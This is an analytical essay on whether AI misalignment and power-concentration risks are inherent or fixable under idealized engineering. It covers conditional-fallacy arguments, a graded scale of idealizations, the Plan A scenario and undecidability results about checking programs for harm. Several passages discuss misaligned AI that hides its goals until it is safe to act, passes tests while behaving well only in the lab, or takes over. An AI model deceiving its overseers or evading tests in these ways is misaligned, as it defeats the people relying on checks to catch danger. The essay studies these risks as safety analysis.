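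Intent alignment can still become a definition by results if the tester applies it loosely. A critic of Christiano's definition considers an AI that learns what its user wants by watching the user's behaviour. If the AI starts with false assumptions about human behaviour, it may infer goals the user never had. The critic asks whether such an AI is trying to do what the user wants and making a mistake, or pursuing something else. A tester who answers only after seeing the outcome can always say that an AI that caused harm was not really trying to do what the user wanted, so intent alignment would rule out every harm too.

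### Holding today's methods fixed

The opposite mistake is to choose present practice as the ideal. The operational part is then R(S, E now) − R(S, E now), which is zero, so every risk looks inherent. Here are three choices of E* for a system with an invented present risk of 10%:

| Ideal conditions (E*) | Remainder | Operational part |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever removes the risk | 0% | 10% |
| Present practice | 10% | 0% |
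| Ten thousand engineers working for fifty years | x | 10% − x |

Only with the last choice does the tester have to find anything out about what better engineering could do.

Hardly anyone would openly call present practice ideal, but including present methods in the definition of the system class has the same effect. Suppose someone in 1990 had applied the test to deep neural networks and defined them as using the sigmoid. The weakening of the training signal would have looked inherent, because replacing the sigmoid would not have counted as engineering. Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster is about "the techniques we actually have", so anyone who cites it as proof that misalignment is inherent is adding the assumption that today's methods are fixed.

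Sometimes it is right to hold the methods fixed. A regulator deciding whether companies may release next year's models needs to know about the methods those companies will actually use. But the regulator shouldn't report the result as a finding about AI in general.

### Wright's rule against "whatever it takes"

Philosophers met the same problem in debates about colour. Crispin Wright wanted to know whether our judgements determine what colour a thing is, or only detect it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains, his method starts from a statement of this form:

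If conditions C hold, then a thing is red if and only if an observer judges that it is red.

If C means "whatever it takes for the observer to judge correctly", the statement is true but trivial. A statement of the same form would be just as true for "square" or "heavier than a brick", so it can't show anything special about colour. Wright therefore requires the conditions to be substantial, meaning that they must list actual circumstances. His own list doesn't guarantee a correct judgement. It requires that the surface be in full view, fairly still and not too far away, that the light be typical of noon outdoors on a cloudy summer's day, and that the observer be attentive and have normal eyesight.

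Wright also requires that the conditions not presuppose the answer. To judge a thing's shape, an observer usually has to look at it from several sides, which works only if the shape stays the same while they look. But adding "its shape stays the same" to C presupposes that the thing has a shape independent of anyone's judgment. A tester might similarly grant the engineers an AI whose goals stay the same while they study it. This assumes that the AI has definite goals and that studying them doesn't change them, both of which may be part of the difficulty. Wright suggests that several observers could look from different sides at once. Engineers could likewise study many identical copies of an AI at once, which would deal with change over time but wouldn't show that the AI has definite goals.

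The closest parallel to "no misalignment" comes from Wright's work on intentions. It seems plausible that attentive people who aren't deceiving themselves intend to do something if and only if they believe they intend to. The lecture notes *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004) call the exclusion of self-deception a whatever-it-takes condition "of the illegitimate kind". This condition excludes the cases in which people are wrong about their own intentions without explaining how to identify them. Adding "and the system is not misaligned" to a description of ideal engineering likewise excludes misaligned systems without explaining how to identify them.

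According to Hossein Khani's *Intention, Judgement-Dependence and Self-Deception*, Wright's solution is to presume that people are not deceiving themselves unless there is strong evidence that they are. This presumption is sensible for people but would be reckless for a new and very powerful AI, because the first strong evidence of misalignment might be a catastrophe.

Wright also avoids triviality by using normal conditions instead of ideal ones, though this works only if "normal" is meant statistically, as how most observers function most of the time. In his 1987 lecture *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*, he points out that "normal" can also mean that nothing prevents the observer from detecting red, which builds in success. The idealized-engineering test is about ideal conditions, so it can't use normal ones, but ideal conditions can still be described without building in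 success. Ten thousand engineers with fifty years and any finite amount of compute would be far from normal, and they might still fail.

### When the condition changes the case

A substantial condition can also mislead if making it true changes the thing being tested. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a red chameleon on a green carpet in a dark room. Suppose that a thing is red if and only if an observer in good light would judge it red. Applying this rule to the chameleon requires imagining the light on. The chameleon would then turn green and the observer would judge it green, so the rule wrongly implies that it was not red in the dark.

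Robert Shope described mistakes of this kind in 1978 and called them the conditional fallacy. They are common in theories that define what someone ought to do or believe by what an ideal version of that person would. The post *dispositions and counterfactual* (2006) gives the example that an ideal version of someone would believe "I am ideal", but the real person shouldn't. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, discusses an example from David Sobel. Suppose that what is good for people is whatever they would want if they were fully informed. Fully informed people never want more information, so information would never be good for anyone, which is absurd.

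The idealized-engineering test is open to the same mistake. Suppose we apply it to the class "AI that makes scientific discoveries people could not make themselves" and assume that everyone involved already knows everything discoverable. They know how to cure every curable disease, so they don't need the system. If they built it anyway, they could check all its work against what they already knew. Much of the real danger comes from people relying on a system whose work they can't check. The idealization removes this reliance, so the test will classify the danger as operational even though nobody has examined a system that people need.

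Wright's repair for the chameleon is to apply the rule only when the light is already on. This prevents the wrong answer but gives no answer about chameleons in the dark. Theories about ideal people offer a better repair for the test. Robertson describes how Sobel and others replace what the ideal person would want with what the ideal person would advise the real one to do. A fully informed adviser may not want to go to the library but can still tell an ignorant person to go. Southwood borrows this "advice model" from Michael Smith to make a theory of morality more sensitive to what people are actually like.

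For AI, the equivalent is to idealize the people who build the system but not the people who use it. The engineers may know everything that can be discovered, but they hand the finished system to operators with ordinary attention spans and ordinary rivals. This fits the definition of the system class, which already includes the system's use.

However, advice can itself change the case. In *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, Hyun (2015) criticises Kate Manne's theory that people have a reason to do something only if they would want to do it after an ideal conversation. Hyun imagines a Ms. Introvert, who is lonely and has a good reason to phone an old friend. Any conversation exhausts her, so after talking to an ideal adviser she would no longer want to phone anyone. Manne tries to handle such cases by considering shorter conversations. If a man is about to drink petrol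 that he thinks is gin, the adviser can recommend that he check what is in the glass, without telling him it is petrol. This works for him but not for Ms. Introvert, because even the shortest conversation exhausts her.

Handing over an ideal AI could have side effects too. If the engineers also hand over its plans, a rival might copy them and leave out whatever made the system safe. The tester can prevent this by stipulating that the engineers hand over only a sealed machine. But rivals would still learn that such a system is possible, which might encourage them to rush. A tester who counts this danger in the remainder should say that it comes from the machine's arrival and not from a fault in the machine.

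### Checks for a hidden assumption

A tester can detect assumed alignment by checking whether the resource can be described without describing the absence of the harm. "Ten thousand engineers for fifty years" passes, because anyone could count the engineers and the years without knowing how the AI turned out. "Oversight good enough to catch any misaligned system" fails, because nobody could confirm that the engineers had it without already knowing which systems were misaligned. "A training method that produces the intended goal" also fails, even though it never mentions misalignment, because it means the same as "a training method that prevents misalignment".

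Interpretability tools, which show what is happening inside an AI, are a harder case. If the tester defines perfect tools as ones that display every number in the system and its effect on every output, the definition assumes nothing about goals. If the tester defines them as tools that reveal what the system is "really after", the test assumes that part of alignment is already solved, because the engineers can recognise a misaligned system. They still might not know how to build an aligned one, so this idealization is circular for undetected misalignment but not for misalignment in general.

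It also helps to ask what finding would show that the risk is inherent. For hallucination in systems that must answer every question, a proof that no computer can answer some of the questions is enough. For misalignment, suppose researchers proved that every possible training method sometimes produces systems with unintended goals, and that no survivable test or inspection can distinguish them from systems with the intended goals. Some people would conclude that misalignment is inherent to trained systems. Others might reply that ideal engineers would find a way around the problem. If they can name one, such as writing the goal into the system directly instead of training it, they have found a possible gap in the result that others can examine. If they insist that there must be a way only because the engineers would otherwise not be ideal, no finding could change their minds.

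The same question also reveals the opposite mistake. Someone who calls misalignment inherent should be able to describe a discovery that would make it operational. If they would dismiss every successful new method as producing "a different kind of AI", their claim is true only because of how they define the class.

The most demanding check is whether there is an effective specification, meaning instructions complete enough for a computer to follow, however large the computer has to be. Suppose a philosopher writes a formal paper saying that an ideal chess program plays the move with the greatest goodness, G. A programmer can write the code that displays the board and reads the opponent's moves, using random numbers as a placeholder for G, but will eventually find that nobody has said how to calculate G. Shannon's exhaustive search passes this check because it includes a procedure for finding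 the best move.

Researchers who study problems by assuming unlimited compute know that one way to fool themselves is to simplify away the hard part. Suppose an AI wants to build a successor that shares its goals. If it can simulate the successor exactly, it can check everything the successor will do. But it would have to be larger than the successor to do that, so each generation would be weaker than the last. This avoids the original problem, which was how an AI could trust a successor at least as capable as itself. A warning sign is that the paper was too easy to write. The remedy is to state exactly what the simplification removed and make it a requirement. In this example, the AI must be able to approve a successor without predicting its every action.

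A tester also assumes solved alignment by letting the engineers foresee everything their AI will ever do. Real developers want AI partly because it will think of things they cannot. The tester should therefore require the engineers to judge the system without knowing all of its future actions.

The other way is to hide the hard part in an undefined term. Because AIXI treats itself as standing outside the world, its equation doesn't cover the possibility that it might drop an anvil on its own head. Someone could propose to fix this by having the agent maximize

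expected reward as AIXI calculates it + X

where X is the value of everything its actions do to its own hardware and thinking. But this only gives the problem a name. Unless someone explains how to calculate X, there is no agent to build.

The same can happen in a description of the ideal conditions. Consider

E* = (ten thousand engineers, fifty years, any finite amount of compute, a)

where a is "the ability to give an AI the intended goals". The other three items look impressively concrete, but only a guarantees success. To find this out, the tester can delete one item at a time and see whether the conclusion survives. If deleting a turns a confident "no risk" into "we don't know", then the conclusion came from a.

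Applied strictly, this check is too severe. Nobody can write a program for being a good engineer, so human skill would always fail the check, and the tester could grant little except compute. It makes more sense to require a specification only for whatever is supposed to remove the harm. For example, if the harm disappears because fifty years of testing would expose a slow leak, it hardly matters that nobody can define the engineers' talent for programming.

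### The defence that a safe design exists

The best reply to the charge of circularity uses the formula for the remainder, the smallest R(d) among designs d in the class that are useful enough. A defender can claim that the class contains a design with no risk of misalignment and that ideal engineers would choose it. This answers the charge because it doesn't define ideal engineers as the ones who succeed, and it might be false. For a program that has to make any molecule for anyone, for example, no design stops the poisoner.

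The trouble is that existence alone can be very easy to establish. Suppose that the class includes every possible program and that an AI receives 100 yes-or-no inputs during its working life. Its behaviour can be written as a table with one line for each sequence of inputs it might have received so far, about 2.5 × 10^30 lines in all, and an output on each line. If there is any safe way for the AI to act that is also useful enough, one of the possible tables describes it. A safe design therefore exists whenever a safe and useful way of acting exists. But to write the table, someone would have to know the right output for every line, which was the original problem. (By Christiano's definition the table may not even be aligned, since it is doubtful that a table tries to do anything.)

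So a defender who has shown only that a safe design exists has not shown that any engineer could make use of it. There are really four questions, which a padlock with a four-digit combination can illustrate:

| Question | For the padlock | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Does a solution exist? | Some combination opens it | Some design in the class is useful enough and lacks the risk |
| Can people find it? | There are 10,000 combinations, so trying one every five seconds takes at most 14 hours | The engineers' search would reach such a design with the resources they have |
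| Can people recognise it? | The lock opens | The evidence would distinguish it from dangerous designs |
| Can they do all this without a critical attempt? | A wrong combination does no damage | They could survive every failure along the way |

For an ordinary padlock, all four answers are yes. If someone has welded the padlock shut, no combination opens it. If it has forty digits instead of four, a combination exists, but nobody will find it by trying every possibility. If a wrong guess sets off a bomb, a person can find the combination only with a lucky first guess or by some method other than guessing.

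Recognition may be the hardest of these for AI. Suppose that engineers have 1,000 designs, exactly one of which is safe. The safe design always passes their test, and each unsafe design has a 1% chance of passing. About ten unsafe designs will pass as well as the safe one, so a design that has passed is only about 9% likely to be safe. If it also passes a second, independent test with the same accuracy, this rises to about 91%. But if the same ten unsafe designs pass every test, perhaps because they behave well until they leave the laboratory, the figure stays at 9% however many tests the engineers run.

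Defining a safe design as one that ideal engineers would judge safe would not help, because it would make an unrecognised danger impossible by definition, even if the ten unsafe designs went on to kill people. Philosophers who define truth as what suitably informed enquirers would believe face a similar complaint. Moretti and Girard's *Antirealism and the conditional fallacy* discusses the charge that this definition has absurd consequences, such as that a rational enquirer must necessarily exist.

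With eleven designs left, only one of them safe, and no better test, the engineers may have to use one and see what happens. If they can survive a failure, they can try the designs in turn and will find the safe one by the eleventh attempt at the latest. If they can't, they have to pick one, with about a 91% chance of disaster.

People who seem to disagree about whether AI is inherently dangerous may be answering different ones of the four questions. Landry and Ellen deny that a lasting safe design exists for self-sufficient machines. Gillen and Barnett doubt that developers will find one with current methods. Bess is unsure that anyone could guarantee a design's safety in advance, which is a doubt about recognition. Yudkowsky mainly fears the critical attempt. A circular idealization assumes the answer to all four questions is yes, so it can't help settle any of these disputes.

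The formula for the remainder needs a correction too. Taking the smallest R(d) in the class assumes that the engineers can find the best design and tell that it is the best. In the example with 1,000 designs, if an unsafe design is certain to cause a catastrophe, the smallest R(d) is zero, but engineers who get only one attempt face a risk of 91%. The test asks what risk would remain if ideal engineers built the system, so the correct figure is

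remainder = the risk from the design that engineers with E* would actually choose + the risk from their search for it

This equals the smallest R(d) only if the engineers can find the best design, recognise it and survive the search.

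## Grading the answer on a scale of idealizations

Two people may agree that AI would never take over "under ideal engineering" but have very different engineers in mind. One imagines today's companies with a few extra years, while the other imagines people who can undo any disaster and start again. Calling the risk inherent or operational hides this difference. It is more informative to ask how much help the engineers would need before the risk disappeared. No standard scale exists, so the one below is a new proposal, and others might reasonably draw its lines elsewhere.

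| Level | What the engineers have |
|---|---|
| 0 | Present practice |
| 1 | More time, money and care, but present methods |
| 2 | Everything that people can learn without a critical attempt, including new methods |
| 3 | Unlimited retries, so that they survive every failure and learn from it |
| 4 | The answers, in a library of everything that anyone could discover |
| 5 | Guaranteed success |

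Each level adds to the ones before it, and a risk's grade is the lowest level at which it disappears. Level 5 removes every risk by definition, so nobody learns anything by assuming it. A risk that remains at level 4 is inherent in the strictest sense, because even engineers who knew everything discoverable could not remove it.

The earlier padlock example illustrates the grades. The four-digit lock has grade 1, because patience is enough to open it. If a wrong guess sets off a bomb, the grade is 2 when people can X-ray the lock and work out the combination from its parts. It is 3 when they can only guess, because they then need to survive their mistakes. The forty-digit lock has grade 4, because in practice someone has to tell people the number. None of the grades below 5 fits the welded lock.

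"Disappears" needs a threshold. A 4% chance of extinction might be good enough for Yudkowsky, who would settle for much worse, but not for a regulator who wants less than one in a thousand. The tester should also allow for risks that rise from one level to the next, as deliberate poisonings did when perfect engineering produced a better toxin. Here are two invented risks:

| Level | Risk A | Risk B |
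|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 5% |
| 1 | 30% | 8% |
| 2 | 12% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 15% |

With a threshold of 0.1%, risk A has grade 3. Risk B has no grade below 5, and better engineering makes it worse. Takeover by misaligned systems may well resemble A, while the danger that the operators of well-aligned systems will seize power looks more like B.

### Takeover by a misaligned system

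Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine both dangers. They use "AGI" for agents that surpass people in virtually every cognitive ability. Their argument that an AGI might take over starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that an AGI with almost any unintended goal would have a reason to disempower humanity if it could. They consider this argument credible but not established, and think establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

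One critic Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer is Sharadin, who argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with the alternatives, and that seizing extreme power seldom promotes a goal better than acquiring a moderate amount. They reply that this depends on the goal. A closed-ended goal such as "have fun tonight" doesn't require extreme power, but more resources always help with "maximize pleasure", which has no limit in time or space. They expect commercial incentives to favour open-ended goals. They add that an agent with a better method than seeking power might still do both, much as people drink water and also look after their health in other ways.

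If they are right about open-ended goals, engineers at level 1 could remove much of the danger by giving every system a closed-ended goal. But the engineers would have to control which goals a system ends up with, and Gillen and Barnett doubt that present methods allow this. The goals would also have to be useful enough for the people deploying the system, and a company that wants an AI to run its business for years will not be satisfied with one whose goal ends the same day.

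Another objection is that a trained AGI might have no overall goal, only habits that different situations trigger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that planning is so useful that a highly capable system will probably learn it, and that habits selected for success could include seeking power anyway. They think research on systems guided by habits instead of plans might reduce the risk, but such a system would not count as AGI under their definition, which includes planning.

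They also offer an analogy that does not depend on instrumental convergence. If people learned that superintelligent aliens with unknown goals were coming to Earth, they would be right to worry, because humans need very specific conditions to flourish and pursuing most possible goals would not preserve those conditions. The analogy gives a good reason to worry at level 0, but it applies less to the higher levels, because engineers can choose how to build an AI and study it beforehand, which nobody could do with the aliens.

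The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks that people could probably solve alignment with enough time, though he doesn't expect them to have it. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he says they cannot simply fix each fault as it appears, because a misaligned AI that understands its situation might hide its goals until it no longer needs to. The worst faults could then become visible only when it is too late. He doubts that a decade of research by humans alone would be enough, but he finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers, each about as able as a human expert and thinking a hundred times faster, could finish the work in a few years.

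In three years, these AIs would do 300 billion researcher-years of work. However, Kokotajlo's estimate also requires them to be aligned and honest. Without that condition, his answer changes from "plausible" back to "probably not". The estimate isn't circular, because the AIs are weaker than the systems they are supposed to make safe and may be easier to align. But his optimism about making the stronger systems safe depends on people aligning the weaker ones first.

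Nobody in this debate uses the scale, so the grades below are interpretations.

| Whose view | Grade of the takeover risk |
|---|---|
| Gillen and Barnett | Probably above 1 |
| Kokotajlo | Probably 2 |
| Yudkowsky | 3 |
| Landry and Ellen | None below 5, for self-sufficient machines over a long enough period |

All four views imply that continuing as we are now is dangerous, so they can sound alike. The difference between grades 2 and 3 matters most in practice, because people can reach grade 2, at least in principle, but not grade 3.

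The grade also depends on how reliable alignment has to be. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith calls a system practically aligned if it does not misbehave on any input it will in fact receive. Suppose an AI would seize power only if someone put it in charge of every army at once. It is practically aligned as long as nobody does. Engineers can therefore achieve practical alignment partly by controlling the inputs, which may be possible at a lower level than making the system safe on every input. But the system is not practically aligned if a rival steals it and gives it the armies. A tester who relies on practical alignment therefore has to include control over the inputs in the description of the class.

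### Power in the hands of the operators

*Extreme power concentration* supposes that people have solved alignment, so that AI reliably does what its operators want, and argues that a serious danger remains. By gradually removing the need for other people, AI would give immense power to whoever controlled it. This could produce states that do not answer to their citizens and are more stable than any earlier totalitarian state. Assuming solved alignment isn't circular here, because AI's obedience to its operators may be what makes the harm possible.

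A completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want, and they may want to dominate everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't accept this as proof that the risk is inherent, because the argument depends on whom the AGI is aligned with. If it is aligned with every being whose interests matter morally, nobody is left outside that group for it to harm.

So the grade again depends on the class of AI. "AGI that tries to do whatever its operators want" probably has no grade below 5, because an engineer who made it refuse a would-be dictator would have built an AI outside that class. "AGI" without that condition might have a lower grade, since engineers could align it with everyone. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that any group has strong incentives to align an AGI with itself, so engineers who know exactly how to serve all of humanity might still build what their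 employer ordered. We therefore have to specify whom "unlimited care" is for, though this hardly matters when the harm is an accident that would kill the employer too.

Better engineering can make the danger worse because people can't use an AGI to carry out a long conspiracy unless they can control it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which a system shares its operators' present goals, from dynamic alignment, in which it keeps up when their goals change. If a company head wants to cure diseases now but wants to rule the country ten years later, a statically aligned system would go on curing diseases, while a dynamically aligned one would help with the coup. The static system is safer in this case, but it no longer does what its operator wants, which brings back the risk of AI takeover.

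Intent alignment seems to require the dynamic kind. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* explains that an intent-aligned system acts on something like a hypothesis about what its operator wants, rather than merely happening to want the same things. When the operator's wishes change, the system should revise its hypothesis and follow the new wishes.

Partial alignment might avoid both dangers if it were good enough to prevent a takeover but not to support a dictatorship. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that it could also produce both, because a system too unreliable to be safe might still obey long enough to commit one catastrophic act. They think many current methods do involve a trade-off between the two dangers in practice. The developers of constitutional AI, which trains a model on another model's feedback, acknowledged that the method makes it easier to train systems that behave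 as their creators intend, including harmful systems.

The two risks also differ in how long they last. If engineers learn to build aligned systems and everyone uses the method, most of the takeover risk is over. The operators keep their power for as long as they have the systems, and operators die, retire and change their minds. If the chance of a successful coup were 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A tester who looked only at the first five years would report about 5%.

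### Nielsen's objection to alignment as the goal

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the main danger from superintelligence is the power it confers, whoever or whatever wields it. On this view, alignment is a subsidiary goal. Nielsen compares it to arm strength for an aspiring Olympic swimmer. Stronger arms help up to a point, but someone who trains only for them will become a weightlifter.

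Nielsen's main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. An aligned system can refuse, but the methods for building it also help other people build systems without its safeguards. Armed forces and idealists who prize truth above all may want such systems. Such a cult is plausible. A historian whom Nielsen quotes says that after attacks by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s, police found enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill more than four million people.

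The grade here depends on whether the laws of nature allow what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity. Nobody knows of one, though there are worrying candidates, such as bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. If such a recipe exists, "a superintelligence that tells anyone any truth they ask for" has no grade below 5, because engineers cannot change whether the recipe works.

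Restricting access to the superintelligence would reduce this risk, but it would increase the risk of concentrating power in the few people who still had access. Engineers could look for a compromise, such as a system that helps everyone with most things and nobody with weapons, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a weapon and keep others from building a system without the restriction.

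Nielsen also argues that alignment research speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Training on human feedback, which Paul Christiano and others developed to make AI behave better, was crucial to the launch of ChatGPT because it made the model polite enough for a mass market. ChatGPT's success helped to start a race. This is a plausible account of one case, but it doesn't show that every advance in alignment has the same effect, or how much sooner the race began. The speedup is also a downside of getting to the ideal conditions, and the idealized-engineering test leaves it out because it assumes those conditions are already met.

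Nielsen raises the best objection to his own pessimism. People in 5000 BCE might have expected ruin if told that each of their descendants would have a thousand times as much destructive power, but those descendants invented the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. If institutions can improve like that again, some of the risk at level 4 would disappear without further engineering. Anyone applying the test should therefore say whether its ideal conditions include better institutions as well as better machines.

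### Difficulty and competence

Carlsmith separates the difficulty of the problem from civilization's competence in dealing with it. The scale allows a rough comparison of the two, since the grade describes the difficulty and the level that people actually reach describes part of their competence. A grade 1 risk is easy by this measure, but it could still kill everyone if companies rush ahead at level 0. A grade 3 risk would threaten even a very wise civilization, because it couldn't bring people back to life, so the wise response would be not to build the system.

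The comparison works less well for power concentration. A country with strong courts, free elections and several competing AI companies may be safe from a coup at both level 0 and level 4. Its competence is in preventing any one group from controlling too much, which engineering skill doesn't measure.

### AI 2040, a near-ideal case

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, describes in detail what unusual competence might achieve. The project, which Kokotajlo leads, presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

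Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the premise in *Introducing Plan A*. America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when that serves their interests. The plan goes roughly as follows:

1. America and China agree to account for nearly all AI chips and to let each other see what the chips are doing.
2. Companies resume training more capable systems under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate.
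3. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts. Millions to billions of these systems then work on alignment, along with most other problems.
4. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the systems are fully aligned, they hand over final control of matters such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

This goes beyond level 1, because the researchers look for new methods and may replace today's AI with a more mathematical kind that they can prove things about. It falls short of level 2, because they don't have time to learn everything they could safely learn. Alexander gives several reasons for not going more slowly, and these would limit the time available to engineers even in a perfectly wise America. Treaties collapse. The START agreements on nuclear arms lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. China might hide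 about 1.5% of its computing power and use it to build a dangerous AI, which the project estimates would take somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so dangerous systems will become easier to build in secret.

The scenario also includes choices its creators would not make. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo accepts the criticism that readers have trouble telling recommendations from predictions. For instance, America pays foreigners a smaller share of the new wealth than its own citizens. Kokotajlo would prefer equal shares in the long run, but expects a real government to be less generous. He has also changed his mind about the start of the plan and would now have America regulate its own companies before asking China to do the same. The year 2040 is partly a storytelling device. Alexander writes that if the aligned systems want until 2100 to be sure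 that superintelligence is safe, people should give them that time.

The project has also run about a hundred exercises in which people play governments, companies and AIs. About ten began with America and China already interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But in roughly two games, the players held AI back for years without making much progress on alignment, then removed the restrictions, and misaligned systems took over. In another game, the AIs were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader. The games show that people who try to act out a careful policy can still think of ways for it to fail, but they can't measure how likely any of these outcomes is, because the players know the project's ideas and invent the results.

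### What the remaining risk means

According to the 80,000 Hours summary of the interview, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. The project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. If the race continues, Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not. For illustration, suppose that Plan A has a 10% chance, that the risk of loss of control without it is 60%, and that total catastrophe and loss of control are the same harm.

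| | Chance of happening | Risk of catastrophe | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10% | 15% | 1.5% |
| Anything else | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Total | 100% | | 55.5% |

If Plan A were certain to happen, the risk would fall from 55.5% to 15%, a relative reduction of 73%.

The computer scientist Fred Brooks reasoned in a similar way about software in 1986. Some of the difficulty of writing software is essential, he argued, because it comes from the complexity of what the software has to do. The rest is accidental and comes from the tools and methods that programmers happen to have. If a fraction f of the work is accidental, then removing all of it reduces the work by a factor of at most

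1/(1 − f)

Making programmers ten times as productive this way would require f to be at least 0.9. With f at 0.73, the limit is 3.7, as in the table.

Brooks's limit applies only if nothing can reduce the remaining risk, so the last 15% isn't necessarily the essential part. Plan A isn't the best that anyone could do. If a better plan cut the risk to 3%, f would be about 0.95 and the risk would be 18.5 times smaller than it is now. The 15% is therefore an estimate of R(S, E) for one particular set of conditions, and the true remainder may be lower. Kokotajlo may also be too optimistic, in which case the risk under Plan A is higher than 15%.

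Kokotajlo mainly fears that regulators will wrongly approve a dangerous system. He calls this concern "kind of inherent in building superintelligence at all", since somebody has to decide whether each system is safe. On the scale, however, the risk from such mistakes is grade 3 or 4 at most, unless no safe design exists. Regulators who could survive their mistakes would eventually learn to avoid them, and regulators with a library of everything discoverable could look up which systems were dangerous. Real regulators have neither advantage, so Kokotajlo may be right that anyone who builds superintelligence has to accept some of this risk. He advises people who find it unacceptable to favour shutting AI development down, which removes the system instead of improving it.

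### If the agreement fails

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson worries about the computing power that would build up while the plan was working. In the scenario, the world's stock grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks if the agreement failed in 2033 (25 times faster), or less than a day if it failed in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

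Under Plan A, each country can destroy the other's data centres if the other cheats. Davidson doubts that a government would go through with this. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to start the destruction, but under Plan A the victim of cheating has to start it, knowing it will probably lose its own data centres too. By then the data centres, factories and robots would make up most of the economy.

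How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. Davidson observes that if an intelligence explosion is already almost certain to kill everyone, making it faster changes little. An example with invented figures shows how large the effect of this belief can be:

| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without any agreement | 60% | 10% |
| Risk if the agreement holds | 15% | 2% |
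| Risk if the agreement fails | 70% | 50% |
| Least chance of holding that makes it worthwhile | 18% | 83% |

The last row comes from setting the risk with an agreement equal to the risk without one. If q is the chance that the agreement holds, the pessimist's equation is 15q + 70(1 − q) = 60, so q is about 0.18. The optimist needs to be much more confident that the agreement will hold, even though its success would cut the optimist's risk by a larger factor.

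Davidson, who is sympathetic to Plan A overall, leans towards stopping the growth of computing power and letting software improve slowly. Countries that abandoned the agreement would then have to build new data centres before they could go much faster. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but points out that people can destroy a data centre but can't uninvent an algorithm. Extra computing power could also help with safety. If the only safe way to build an AI takes ten times as much computing power, developers with plenty to spare can use that method, while developers in a world that has stopped building data centres may be tempted to use the unsafe one.

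In the discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement, a commenter argues that neither approach goes far enough, because researchers might publish a method so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI. The commenter would restrict the spread of new ideas as well as chips. Someone replies that this would have some benefits but make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Plan A relies on outside scientists and rival companies to catch the regulators' mistakes, so secrecy would weaken its protection against the failure that Kokotajlo fears most.

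## What proofs of impossibility and of correctness can show

Kokotajlo's regulators, who have to decide whether each new system is safe, would ideally have a proof. If someone proved that no useful system of some class can be safe, no engineer could get around it, because neither unlimited time nor a library of everything discoverable can overturn a theorem. A theorem is therefore the strongest possible evidence of a remainder. In the notation, it would have to show that

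R(d) > 0 for every design d in class S with U(d) ≥ u

A few theorems have this form, such as the earlier result that any system that must answer every question of first-order logic will get some wrong. But most theorems that people cite about AI safety show that no single method can correctly sort all designs into safe and dangerous ones. Engineers might still be able to build a safe system and know that it is safe.

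### A checker for harm

Many of these theorems go back to Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues extend the result from stopping to harm:

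1. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it harms nobody by itself.
3. Write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
4. The new program does harm exactly when T stops, so the checker's verdict on it also settles whether T stops.
5. Turing proved that nothing can settle this for every T and I, so the checker for harm can't exist.

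The argument works whatever counts as harmful behaviour, because Rice's theorem (1953) covers any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. The proof replaces the harmful act in step 3 with the behaviour in question. (If a program that does nothing already has the property, the proof uses the opposite property.) The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is shorter than a hundred lines.

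Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, but this depends heavily on their definition of containment. A control strategy has to stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and let it run otherwise, so a strategy that blocks harmless programs counts as a failure. An engineer who is willing to block some harmless programs can drop the second requirement, and the theorem no longer rules out containment. How many harmless programs the engineer can block depends on the minimum usefulness.

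### No master key

Suppose that three checkers never give a wrong answer but sometimes give none. Here are some invented results for three safe programs:

| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | Safe | No answer | Safe |
| Checker B | Safe | Safe | No answer |
| Checker C | No answer | Safe | Safe |

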